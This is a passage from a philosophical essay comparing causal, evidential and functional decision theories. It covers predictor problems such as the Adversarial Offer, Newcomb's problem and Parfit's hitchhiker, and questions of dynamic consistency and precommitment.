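The causal theorist also changes her mind, but at a different time. The figures below follow from the set-up above, assuming the predictor is equally accurate about agents who commit late.

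| When she can bind herself to taking one box | Causal decision theorist | Evidential decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines her | Would pay up to $979,000 | Would pay up to $979,000 |
| After the examination, before she sees the boxes | Would want at least $1,000 | Would pay up to $979,000 |
| After she sees the boxes | Would want at least $1,000 | Would want at least $1,000 |

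The evidential theorist can defend herself much as the causal theorist did. Her commitment is evidence of what the boxes contain only if she makes it before she looks. Oesterheld and Conitzer say it would be hypocritical for her to accept this defence of her own theory and reject the corresponding defence of CDT.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also list other such cases for the evidential decision theorist, including Parfit's hitchhiker and Arntzenius's baseball bets. Once the driver has taken the stranded hitchhiker to town, paying him is no longer evidence that he will rescue her, so an evidential decision theorist keeps her money, although she would have committed to paying while she was still in the desert. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a further case with several choices in which evidential decision theorists predictably do worse than causal ones. He thinks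 such comparisons prove little, because for almost any two theories one can find a case that favours either.

An evidential decision theorist who wants to object to the buyer's behaviour therefore has to say what is wrong with this particular inconsistency.

### What changes between the two days

Oesterheld and Conitzer answer by asking what happens between the times at which the agent disagrees with herself. In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist loses her influence over the opaque box when the predictor observes her. When the boxes are transparent, the evidential theorist loses what Oesterheld and Conitzer call evidential control when she sees the contents. In both cases, an event gives the agent a reason to judge differently afterwards.

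They find no such event in the case with the opt-out fee. The seller made his prediction on Sunday, so the buyer can't influence the boxes on either Monday or Tuesday. She doesn't learn anything about them either, since the seller did not try to predict whether she would pay the fee. Yet on Monday she would pay 20 cents to avoid a purchase that, on Tuesday, will look to her like a gain of at least 50 cents. They conclude that the difference arises only because CDT treats a present choice differently from past and future ones.

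*A plan-based causal decision theory* (Rothfus, 2022) similarly attributes the agent's preference for the $35 room in Spencer's two-room case to an "awkward discrepancy" in how causal theorists value present and future acts.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider the inconsistency worse because it leads to a Dutch book. Critics of an inconsistency usually object that it exposes the agent to a sure loss, and defenders often argue that it doesn't.

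A causal theorist can reply that something does happen between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer gains control over whether she buys, which she could only predict on Monday. Schwarz's reply to Ahmed in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* also relied on the point that an agent controls only her present act.

The reply is correct about what she controls, but it doesn't make the case much like Newcomb's problem. In any series of choices, a person's later self controls the later ones, and we normally expect her earlier and later selves to agree if her goals and information stay the same. Here they disagree only because, following CDT, she counts the link between her purchase and an empty box when she forecasts the purchase but ignores it when she makes the purchase. Causal theorists think a present act should be treated this way, but pointing out that the purchase is a present act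 on Tuesday won't reassure someone who doubts that.

The same test applies to the commitment defence. The seller makes his prediction between Saturday and Tuesday. If the buyer binds herself to a box on Saturday, the seller is more likely to leave it empty, but buying a box on Tuesday cannot affect its contents. The prediction therefore explains why she ranks buying below declining on Saturday and above it on Tuesday. This explanation is not available on Monday, because the seller has already made his prediction. If she pays that day to bind herself to declining, she is paying to avoid a purchase she would gladly make immediately if she could.

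The causal reply therefore works only for a commitment she makes before the seller last gathers information about her. It does not work for the opt-out fee or a device she buys on Monday. Nor would it work for a payment on Saturday if the seller had already filled the boxes using a scan from the week before. The payment would still be an ordinary causal act, since it would stop her from buying, but the seller's prediction would no longer separate her two judgements.

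Oesterheld and Conitzer are cautious about how strong this argument is. They think decision theorists need to do more work on what cases with several decisions can show, though the original offer would still be a problem even if such cases were set aside.

### Four definitions of consistency

Whether the buyer is inconsistent also depends on how we define inconsistency. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, compares several definitions. He considers ideally rational agents whose basic desires stay the same and who learn nothing relevant about the world between their choices. A plan lists an act for each choice. It is "choosable" if the agent could rationally select it from all possible plans, and "implementable" if she could rationally choose each of its acts when the time came.

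Schwarz's results depend on which version of CDT the agent follows. Both versions he compares use her beliefs at the time of choice. Permissive CDT lets her choose any ratifiable option, meaning one that still looks best if she assumes she will choose it. Best-equilibrium CDT, which he prefers, lets her choose only the best of the ratifiable options.

| Requirement | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
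|---|---|---|
| A choosable plan is implementable | Holds, except perhaps in unusual cases | Fails |
| If a plan maximises expected utility, so does each of its acts once she has performed the earlier ones | Schwarz rejects it | Schwarz rejects it |
| If a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it stays choosable as she carries it out | Holds | Fails |
| If a plan looks best assuming she will follow it, so does each of its acts on the same assumption | Holds, given two further assumptions | Holds, given two further assumptions |

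Schwarz rejects the requirement in the second row because some plans look best to a causal theorist only while she believes she won't follow them. In Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance problem, the agent chooses boxes and then bets on whether the predictor was right. If she expects to take one box, taking both and betting that he was wrong looks best. Once she has taken both, she no longer has that expectation, so the bet no longer looks good.

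The last row depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent always knows what her later self would do if she made a given choice now. The second, more technical, is that if she is certain she will perform an act and then follow the rest of a plan, she is also certain that she would follow the rest if she performed the act. The first assumption fails when her later self would face a tie and she doesn't know how she would break it. Schwarz calls some of these cases "bizarre" and leaves them open.

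To show that best-equilibrium CDT violates the requirement in the first row, Schwarz adds a coin to Newcomb Insurance. The agent can take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor always foresees which of these three options she will choose, but not how the coin will land. The payoffs are otherwise as before, with $100 in the opaque box if he predicted one box.

If she had to choose a complete plan, the only one she could rationally choose would be to toss the coin and then bet against the predictor, which gains her $75 on average. If she makes the choices separately, she can gain $125. She knows that she will later bet on the predictor, so she can rationally take one box, find the $100 and win the $25 bet. She couldn't rationally choose the same two acts as a plan, because if the opaque box were full, taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would gain her $175.

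The case matters for the commitment defence because the agent is better off if she cannot bind herself. Schwarz notes that if she could bind her later choice at the first stage, she should not do so. Being able to choose both acts together would help her if the contents of the box stayed the same, but it makes the box less likely to be full. So an agent can end up richer because she fails a plausible test of consistency.

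He uses a different example to argue against the requirement in the third row, which he says is the most popular definition in the literature. An agent decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another, and she is certain that a predictor has foreseen both choices. If the predictor predicted that she would press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. Otherwise, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing for anything else.

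At the start, pressing both buttons is the only ratifiable plan. Pressing only the first would give her $12, but she would then think she could have had $15 by pressing neither. Once she has pressed the first button, pressing neither is no longer an option, so stopping there becomes ratifiable. Stopping is worth $2 more than pressing both, so under best-equilibrium CDT she should abandon her plan.

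Schwarz doubts that this definition deserves its popularity. If it would be irrational for an agent to carry out a plan, he sees no reason why her attitude to the plan should stay the same while she carries it out.

His definitions help locate the inconsistency in the opt-out case. The orthodox buyer judges the boxes by the beliefs she had before deliberating. If she could choose a complete plan on Monday, she would refuse the opt-out and buy the better-looking box. Choosing one step at a time, she pays the fee, so she cannot implement that plan. But if she somehow refused the fee, she would go on to buy the box as planned. She therefore fails the test in the first row and passes the popular one in the third. Schwarz finds no interesting difference between planning and implementing in this case on his own version of CDT.

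A commitment made before the prediction fits these definitions less neatly. In Schwarz's sense, a plan to take one box in Newcomb's problem is only a list of acts, and taking one box on Tuesday has no effect on Sunday's prediction. Signing a contract on Saturday, which does affect the prediction, is an additional act, so an agent who signs and would otherwise have taken both boxes need not have changed her mind about any plan.

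In the comments on Schwarz's post, Gallow proposes a weaker requirement, that an agent should have at least one plan she may both choose and carry out. He argues that CDT fails to meet even this in his three-box case, where the agent takes a box and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. No plan to swap is permissible at the start, because she could take the next box immediately and save the $60. But whichever box she takes, CDT then requires her to swap. Schwarz replies that none of the plans is choosable in his sense, but accepts that the popular definition appears to fail if one asks instead which plans are permissible.

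In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow acknowledges that such behaviour can be exploited and leads to poverty in the long run, but he urges caution about treating this as a refutation. He thinks causal theorists should instead reconsider when a choice from a few options counts as part of a choice from a larger set.

### Rothfus on the price of consistency

Gerard Rothfus is less willing to give up consistency. In his dissertation, *The Logic of Planning*, he defends the principle that a rational agent's own attitudes never prevent her from carrying out a plan that was best at the outset. He accepts that CDT gives better advice than evidential decision theory in Newcomb problems, but also Ahmed's argument that CDT is dynamically inconsistent.

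His solution is to require that a rational agent regard her acts as evidence only of what she thinks they cause. He calls this requirement Autonomy. He proves that causal decision theorists who satisfy it are dynamically consistent, and he gives a method for turning violations of it into inconsistencies. If rationality requires Autonomy, CDT and EDT recommend the same acts to fully rational agents.

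The buyer violates Autonomy because she regards buying box 1 as evidence that it is empty, although buying it does not empty it. If Rothfus is right, she is not fully rational, and her inconsistency need not count against a theory of full rationality. But she believes this because she has good evidence that the seller can predict her. It would be strange to call her irrational for trusting that evidence, and ignoring his record would hardly help her avoid her losses.

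*Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice* (Huttegger and Rothfus, 2021) treats a plan as a kind of conditional, roughly "if I reach this point, I will do that". Dynamic consistency then limits how an agent's valuation of these conditionals may change over time. Rothfus also argues in his dissertation that whether an agent who follows EDT is consistent depends on how we interpret these conditionals.

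In a 2018 talk, he used an example from Brian Skyrms to argue that evidential theorists fare little better than causal ones. The resulting article, *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice*, extends this criticism to every decision theory that satisfies its two attractive postulates, given the critics' own assumptions about agents' beliefs.

Someone who accepts this result can reject the assumptions, give up one of the postulates or tolerate some inconsistency. Whichever she chooses, she can reject CDT merely because it is inconsistent under those assumptions only if she also rejects every other theory that satisfies the postulates. The result does not imply that all inconsistencies are equally serious, or that an agent who follows one of these other theories would pay the seller's opt-out fee.

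A causal theorist could still answer Oesterheld and Conitzer by finding a case in which EDT leads to a sure loss even though nothing relevant happens between the agent's choices. In 2015, Conitzer published a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists based on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an agent wakes without knowing whether she has already woken and forgotten it. But her memory loss happens between her choices and could explain why she judges them differently.

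## Does the best policy settle which act is rational?

Some critics of CDT think that anyone who uses the commitment defence concedes the whole dispute. If the buyer would pay on Saturday to become someone who declines, they argue, she already accepts that declining is the better way to behave, so she should decline on Tuesday. More generally, they think she should judge her acts by the policies they belong to, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation one may face. Their argument applies to the Adversarial Offer as follows.

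1. Before the seller makes his prediction, CDT ranks a policy of declining above a policy of buying.
2. Someone who declines without a device gets the same result as someone who pays to commit, and gets it free.
3. A decision theory should recommend the act that its followers would have wanted to commit to.
4. So one should judge acts by the policies they belong to.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a version of each premise. They point out that followers of both CDT and EDT would commit to taking one box if they knew in advance that they would face a Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. They consider it wasteful to rely on such commitments when one could act as one would have committed to act. And if committing to something is rational, they write, "it should also be rational to predictably behave as though one has precommitted".

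In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) discusses an earlier claim similar to the third premise. Gauthier held in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. Greene similarly thinks the rational act is whatever the most successful decision theory recommends.

### How functional decision theory handles the offer

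According to functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the theory with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reason alike in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because she cannot influence her twin and, whatever her twin does, defecting gets her $1,000 more. A functional decision theorist cooperates, because she expects her twin to reach the same conclusion she does.

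Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, both will give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence" and think it also holds between an agent and a predictor who models her reasoning.

Their paper predates the Adversarial Offer, but their rule is easy to apply to it. When the buyer imagines her decision procedure producing the choice to buy box 1, she also imagines the seller's model of her producing the same choice three times in four. Buying is then worth −$0.25 and declining is worth $0, so she declines. She doesn't need a commitment device or an earlier resolution, and she would decline even if she first heard of the offer on Tuesday.

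This depends on how the seller makes his predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish predictors from statistical correlates such as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, which does not model anybody's reasoning. Suppose the seller reaches his 75% accuracy by testing for a gene that affects which box people lean towards. On FDT, the buyer should then treat the contents of the boxes as fixed, as a causal decision theorist would, and buy a box. If the correlation holds for people who reason as she does, she will lose 25 cents on average.

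A functional decision theorist might doubt that a gene could predict someone who chooses by working through an argument. But if she accepts the seller's record, she has to find out how he achieves it before she can decide. An evidential decision theorist only needs to know how often he is right about people like her.

An agent who follows FDT must also reason about impossibilities. If her decision procedure outputs "decline", it could not have output anything else from the same inputs, just as 6288 and 1048 could not add up to 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but they regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians manage to reason about unproved conjectures even though each conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

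MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, think the gap is more serious. They say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how a functional decision theorist could find out what depends on her procedure, whereas someone applying CDT can in principle learn an act's effects from a randomised experiment.

Another objection is that functional decision theorists are deluded, since they act as if they could control abstract functions and past events. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theorists are no better off in a deterministic world, where an agent can perform only one act but chooses it by imagining herself performing others. This is a fair answer to the objection, but it doesn't settle which impossible situations are worth imagining.

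### What causal decision theory concedes on Saturday

A causal theorist can object that CDT never ranked a policy of declining as the best policy. On Saturday, CDT ranks the acts available then, such as signing a contract or waiting. It recommends signing because of the effects, as it would recommend any other useful purchase.

The buyer hopes on Saturday that she will decline on Tuesday, because she expects to be 25 cents better off if she does. But she can hope for this without thinking it would be rational to decline, just as a chess player can hope that her opponent will blunder. The comparison is imperfect because the buyer's later self, unlike the opponent, wants the same thing as she does. Their disagreement is therefore uncomfortable, but it does not show that the buyer should follow her earlier self.

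The first premise also depends on when the agent evaluates her plans. Greene restates Gauthier's proposal as the principle that if following a plan maximises expected utility at some earlier time, the agent should carry out its later steps when the time comes. As Greene points out, this doesn't specify which earlier time. The principle can therefore support either act, because a causal theorist planning on Saturday would choose to decline the Adversarial Offer, while one planning on Monday would choose to buy the better-looking box.

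Greene considers McClennen's proposal to fix the date at the moment when the agent actually made her resolution. But then the principle doesn't help someone who first hears about the offer on Tuesday. Greene would instead start from the moment when the agent could first adopt a decision theory. If a predictor made his prediction before she was born, no theory she adopted could have influenced him. Greene says that studying the effects on that prediction would mean studying whatever process produces such agents, not their rationality.

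According to FDT, if the seller's model and the buyer's reasoning carry out the same procedure, they are related in the way the two calculators are, whether the seller ran the model last Sunday or a century ago. But the argument then relies on the claim that subjunctive dependence should guide choice as causal dependence does, and no longer on anything the causal theorist concedes on Saturday. A causal theorist who pays for a contract has not accepted that claim.

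### Why aren't causal decision theorists rich?

The second premise, that declining without a device achieves the same result for free, is true of average winnings. But causal theorists object that those who decline usually face fuller boxes than those who buy, and they think we should compare people who face the same boxes.

Someone who confidently declines passes up an expected gain of $1.625. Someone who buys a box loses money on average, but would have gained at least $1.25 on average by buying the other box. Given what was in the boxes, declining was not the best choice for either of them.

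The critic can answer that nobody gets to choose with the contents held fixed in this way. If the decliner had been the kind of person who buys, the seller would probably have predicted that, and she would have lost money on average. Both comparisons are correct, but the first is about changing an act and the second is about changing a person's whole way of choosing.

Causal theorists have long said that predictors can make any disposition profitable. Gibbard and Harper, and later David Lewis, used this to explain why people who take both of Newcomb's boxes end up poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares give the extreme example of a rule that chooses whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make anyone who follows this rule rich, but nobody would conclude that the rule is rational.

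They answer that such a predictor rewards people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they choose. Greene agrees that Newcomb's predictor does not reward irrationality as such. He reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as claiming only that it rewards an act it expects, which happens to be irrational. In his view, causal theorists should accept that rational agents do worse in this case.

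The Adversarial Offer makes their position harder to defend. The seller does fill both boxes when he expects someone to decline, but people who decline never collect the money. They get $0 whether or not he predicted their choice, and every buyer could also have got $0 by declining.

To show what a comparison between theories would have to assume, Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could make everyone in a population follow a given theory, through education for example. He scores the theory by the average utility that would result. In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small sum and z the large one, and suppose EDT would have everyone take one box and CDT both. CDT then scores higher if imposing it instead of EDT would raise the probability of a two-box prediction by less than x/z. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, this threshold is a tenth of a percentage point, so even a very slight influence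 on the predictor favours EDT.

One can score theories in the same way for the Adversarial Offer. A theory that has everyone decline scores $0. If f is the probability that people who follow a buying theory find money in the box they buy, their theory scores

3f − 1 dollars,

which is better than declining if f is above 1/3. If the seller adapts to the new theory and still predicts correctly three times in four, f is only 1/4. If he made his predictions while everyone was declining, and the policy-maker then converted them all to buying, f would be much higher and they would make money.

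A causal theorist can accept all these figures. She judges imposing a theory by its effects, as she would any other act. She can agree that a policy-maker should make people decline and still think that each person, on Tuesday, would do better to buy.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz argues that the dispositions that do well in Newcomb's problem do not necessarily do well in other problems. In his example, Newcomb's Revenge, an agent again chooses between taking only an opaque box and taking both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A demon has predicted what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem, and has put $1 million in the opaque box only if he expects her to take both boxes there.

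Schwarz confirms in reply to a reader that everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. Those who would take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and those who would take both leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think anyone is more likely to face one demon than the other, so he denies that one-boxers can expect to do better overall.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated cases like this. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. Newcomb's Revenge isn't fair in this sense because the money depends on what she would do in another problem. Schwarz doesn't see why it is any less fair than the original Newcomb's Problem, since both demons give a million to people with a certain disposition.

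An agent in Newcomb's problem can get the million by predictably one-boxing, whereas no choice she could make in Newcomb's Revenge would help her. This difference is a good reason to set Newcomb's Revenge aside when asking how to choose in a single problem. It is a weaker reason when evaluating whole policies, because a policy for life includes an instruction for Newcomb's problem, and that instruction affects how the demon in Newcomb's Revenge treats the agent.

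Suppose both demons are always right, and that she has a probability n of meeting the first and r of meeting the second. An instruction to take one box in Newcomb's problem is then worth

$1,000,000 × n + $1,000 × r,

and an instruction to take both is worth

$1,000 × n + $1,001,000 × r.

Taking one box is the better instruction if n is greater than about 1.001 × r. So this way of judging policies makes the right choice in Newcomb's problem depend on which demon is more common.

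The same could happen to a policy of declining the Adversarial Offer. If an infallible benefactor gave $1 to everyone he expected to buy a box from the seller, buying would be the better policy for an agent who met the benefactor more than a quarter as often as she met the seller.

One reader replies to Schwarz that people constantly decide whether to trust each other by judging character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, whereas predictors like the second demon are rare. The point about trust seems right, though another comment on his post questions how many of these everyday cases are Newcomb problems, since people also care about integrity, reputation and each other. Either way, the defence of FDT now relies on a claim about which predictors are common, which is a weaker position than claiming that FDT wins in every fair problem.

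Fairness is also hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes anyone who acts as a certain functional decision theorist would. She will always lose, while followers of other theories might win. The game seems unfair to her, although its payoffs depend only on what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares do not yet have a general way to separate such games from fair ones.

### Rational irrationality

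The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that a theory should recommend whatever its followers would have wanted to commit to. Parfit's man with the robber in his house seems to be a counterexample, since his ravings are not rational even though it is rational for him to take the drug that causes them. A causal theorist can likewise say that it is rational for the buyer to make herself decline, but that this does not make declining rational.

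Schwarz's view that a bound agent decides nothing when the time comes strengthens the objection. If he is right, the buyer whose friend is holding her money does not rationally decide to decline. Her success shows that it is useful for the purchase not to happen, but not that a buyer who still has her own money and is free to spend it would choose well by declining.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the act is what matters in practice, whatever produced it, but they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of choice would endorse. CDT does badly by this standard, because agents who follow it would replace it with a different procedure (son-of-CDT) if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares ask us to imagine hiding books on decision theory from people we love, in case those people adopt the correct theory and do worse as a result.

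This would be strange, but it isn't impossible. If a robber were about to threaten your daughter, you might well hope that she would behave irrationally. DiGiovanni compares the dispute to one about consequentialism, the view that right acts are those with the best consequences. People who try to calculate consequences every time may do worse than people who follow fixed rules. He thinks this is no objection to consequentialism, because consequentialism can recommend following the rules and still be the standard for judging them.

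Greene's case for the third premise is more systematic. He compares decision theorists to pharmacists testing a drug, who vary one thing and hold others fixed. If we vary the act in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes leaves people $1,000 richer, but if we vary the theory they follow, theories that recommend taking one box leave them far richer. Greene thinks much of the disagreement about the problem is really about which of these to vary.

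He would vary the theory. Weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all prevent people from getting what they want, but he finds it odd to count rationality as another handicap. He suggests that among people with equal ability, beliefs and luck, those who do best should be the most rational. The causal theorist will answer that the decliner and the buyer still differ in luck, because they face different boxes.

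I think the argument stops making progress here, because the experiment can show what follows from varying either the act or the theory, but not which one rationality is about.

Accepting the third premise in general also has a price, as another case from *Functional Decision Theory* illustrates. A blackmailer has information that would cost him and his victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. He can start a program that will publish it unless she sends him $1,000 within a day, and once it is running he cannot stop it. He starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. Suppose he wrongly expects a refuser to pay nine times in 10,000. Someone with a policy of refusing then loses

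0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900

on average, while someone with a policy of paying loses $1,000. Refusing is the better policy as long as the blackmailer makes this mistake less than once in a thousand times.

Suppose he has made the mistake and the victim is holding his letter. She loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. Followers of CDT and EDT would pay. A functional decision theorist would refuse, even though she knows that the blackmailer was wrong about her. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this conclusion is odd but defend it because people who refuse rarely receive such letters.

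One way to avoid this result is Gauthier's later condition that following a plan must leave the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. Greene calls this a retreat from the original proposal. A buyer who declines meets the condition, but the victim with the letter does not, because without her policy she would have paid $1,000 and kept the rest. So one can think the buyer should decline without also thinking that people should always do what they would have wanted to commit to.

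### Two changes in one

Judging acts by policies involves two separate changes to CDT. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish them using causal graphs that represent an agent's decision rule separately from her decision. The rule specifies what she will do given each thing she might observe. They conclude that to act as she would ideally have committed to act, she must choose a rule instead of an act, and she must also stop taking into account what she has observed.

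In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a causal theorist who can see the million takes one box only if she asks which rule would have been best before she saw anything. She must both choose a rule instead of an act and ignore what she sees. If she chooses a rule but still takes the visible million into account, a rule of taking both boxes looks $1,000 better than a rule of taking one. If she ignores what she sees but chooses only an act, she holds the prediction fixed and again takes both.

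Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* builds both changes into its formula for FDT. The agent considers each policy π and works out

the sum, over all outcomes o, of U(o) × P(o, given that her algorithm outputs π),

where U(o) is the utility of the outcome. She picks the policy with the highest total and only then looks up what it says about her actual observations. A hitchhiker who has already reached town can therefore reason that, had she not been going to pay her driver, she would have died in the desert. The 2017 paper uses a simpler definition, on which she chooses only her procedure's output for her present observations, but Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer the version with whole policies.

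In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer sees two closed boxes and learns nothing about their contents. The offer gives her no reason to ignore her observations, because doing so would make no difference. If she is a causal decision theorist, choosing a rule is enough to make her decline, provided her rule influenced the seller's prediction.

MacDermott and colleagues classify theories by whether they are evidential, causal or functional, and by whether they are "updateful" or "updateless". An updateful theory evaluates acts given what the agent has observed, and an updateless theory evaluates rules without using those observations. Ordinary EDT and CDT are updateful, and standard FDT is updateless. The last two columns of the table give MacDermott and colleagues' results. The first column shows what their definitions imply for the Adversarial Offer, assuming that the seller's prediction depends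 on the buyer's decision rule.

| | Adversarial Offer | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Decline | Take both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Buy | Take both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Decline | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Decline | Take one | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Decline | Take one | Defect |
| FDT | Decline | Take one | Cooperate |

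Only ordinary CDT recommends buying. EDT also judges single acts, but it recommends declining. An evidential decision theorist can reach that verdict on Tuesday without considering any policy or earlier point of view. So even if declining is clearly right, that fact alone does not favour judging acts by policies.

Support for policies would have to come from other cases. One candidate is the termite letter, which Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He writes to her only if either the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay.

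An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because paying would be proof that she has no termites. But paying is a worse policy than refusing, because it changes when she receives letters without changing whether she has termites. If the rumour has a 50% chance of being true, refusing costs her $500,000 on average and paying costs $500,500.

Yet CDT also refuses to pay, and it does so by judging a single act. Updateful FDT apparently gets both cases right, since it declines the seller's boxes and, as MacDermott and colleagues expect, disagrees with EDT about the letter. So someone who wants to decline the boxes and refuse to pay the predictor could adopt a theory that evaluates acts and takes observations into account, if she can make sense of that theory's notion of dependence.

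In the table, the updateless theories differ from all the others only when the boxes are transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that most people think it rational to take both boxes in that case. They reply that the choice is equivalent to whether to pay the driver who rescued you from the desert, and that many people think you should pay. They add that an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the boxes, whereas a functional decision theorist never expects to be worse off for learning something. These arguments are about what to do after seeing what a predictor has done, which the buyer of a closed box has not seen.

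## Commitments made before any offer is known

A buyer who first hears of the Adversarial Offer on Tuesday has missed her chance to commit on Saturday. A causal theorist can reply that the buyer could have bound herself years ago, before any seller had examined her, to refuse every offer of this kind, even though she didn't yet know about this particular seller.

Whether CDT recommends such a general commitment depends on how much the buyer expects it to save her. If she thinks she has a one in a thousand chance of meeting such a seller, the commitment saves her an average of 0.001 × $0.25, or a fortieth of a cent, so even a one-cent cost of committing would outweigh it. If the boxes cost $1 million each and the prize were $3 million, the same chance would make the commitment worth $250.

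If the offer is small or unlikely, the commitment is therefore not worth making by CDT's standards. If the seller turns up anyway, she will buy a box. A causal theorist cannot fault her for not committing, because CDT implies that she was right not to. He can say that the loss was too unlikely to be worth guarding against, as many losses are. But she could still have avoided this loss without any precautions, by declining the offer on Tuesday.

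### Refusing good offers too

A general commitment also has to cover offers whose details she doesn't yet know. The simplest rule would be never to buy a box from anyone who has predicted her choice. This would protect her from the adversarial seller but also cut her off from a generous one. Imagine someone who charges $1 a box and puts $3 in the box he expects her to buy, or in one chosen at random if he expects her to buy neither. If he is right three times in four, buying from him gains her at least

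0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25

on average. CDT would have told her to buy from him, so the rule costs her at least $1.25 each time she meets him. It saves her 25 cents each time she meets the adversarial seller. She should adopt it only if she expects to meet adversarial sellers at least five times as often as generous ones.

She could instead adopt a narrower rule, to refuse any purchase that loses money on average given the seller's record. This would treat both sellers correctly, but she can't rely on herself to apply it, because resolve cannot make a causal decision theorist decline on Tuesday. A friend could apply it for her, but he would have to judge each offer while she insisted that one of the boxes was probably full.

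She would also have to be careful extending the rule beyond purchases, since it might then commit her not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, where abstaining would do her no good. She therefore wants a rule that takes account of predictions she can still influence and ignores correlations she can't.

Even with an adversarial seller, always declining may not be the best policy to commit to. Cooper and colleagues describe a seller who runs four simulations of the buyer, each randomising independently if her policy is random. If all four buy the same box, he puts $3 in the other one. If all four decline, he puts $3 in a box chosen at random, and if they disagree, he leaves both boxes empty. The best policy is to buy a box about 4.6% of the time. All four simulations will then usually decline, so when the buyer does buy, she usually pays $1 for an even chance of $3. By their formula, this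 policy gains her about 1.1 cents per offer on average, while always declining gains her nothing.

### Spohn's early decision

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) suggests that a rational agent may not need any warning because she has already decided. Spohn had defended taking both of Newcomb's boxes since 1976, but he came to see the usual excuse, that the predictor rewards irrationality, as self-pitying and wrong. He now thinks causal decision theorists should take one box and can do so without giving up their theory.

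Spohn separates an agent's decision from the act it leads to. He treats a decision as a state of mind made up of beliefs, desires and an intention. It causes the act, but it can have other effects, since people reveal their intentions through their expressions and gestures. In the toxin puzzle, a decision made before midnight causes both the brain scanner's reading and the drinking the next day. Spohn thinks the agent should decide to drink, because the decision brings her the reward.

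Spohn then suggests that Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The predictor's success needs an explanation, and since neither the act nor the prediction causes the other, something else must cause both. Ellery Eells had proposed that an unknown earlier factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision. On that account, an agent who knows her own decision learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, and she should take both boxes. Spohn proposes instead that the decision itself is the common cause, in which case deciding to take one box helps cause the predictor to put the million in the opaque box.

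Spohn illustrates the difference with a variant of the smoking lesion problem in which the desire to smoke causes cancer. An agent who could choose whether to have the desire should choose not to have it, even though smoking does no harm. In the ordinary version, where a gene causes both the desire and the cancer, he agrees with other causal theorists that the agent may as well smoke.

The obvious difficulty is that someone who first learns of Newcomb's problem while standing in front of the boxes seems to decide only then, after the prediction. Spohn answers that she may have been "committed to one-box all along" and discovers this by deliberating. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and he thinks they can have unexamined decisions too. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account, but he thinks it is the only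 one and that it doesn't affect what he says about the toxin puzzle.

Schwarz presents Spohn as recommending that we all bind ourselves to one-boxing in advance, in case we ever face Newcomb's problem. Spohn's 2012 article makes a slightly different claim, that an agent can have decided early enough "simply by being rational". If this were true of the buyer, it would help her greatly. When she thought about the boxes on Tuesday, she would find that she had been set on declining all along. The seller would have based his prediction on that decision, so it would have influenced what he put in the boxes.

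But if she has always reasoned as an orthodox causal decision theorist, she will find that she was always going to buy. Spohn can reply that such a person was not fully rational, because deciding early to decline would have served her better. That is a reason to have decided earlier, but it comes too late for someone who didn't. An early decision also has to last until Tuesday. Spohn builds this into his definition by requiring that a person who has really decided refuse even to consider changing her mind. The buyer's early decision is therefore much like the habit of not reconsidering that Bales describes, and it holds only as long as she doesn't reopen the question.

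### What Newcomb's Revenge adds to the price

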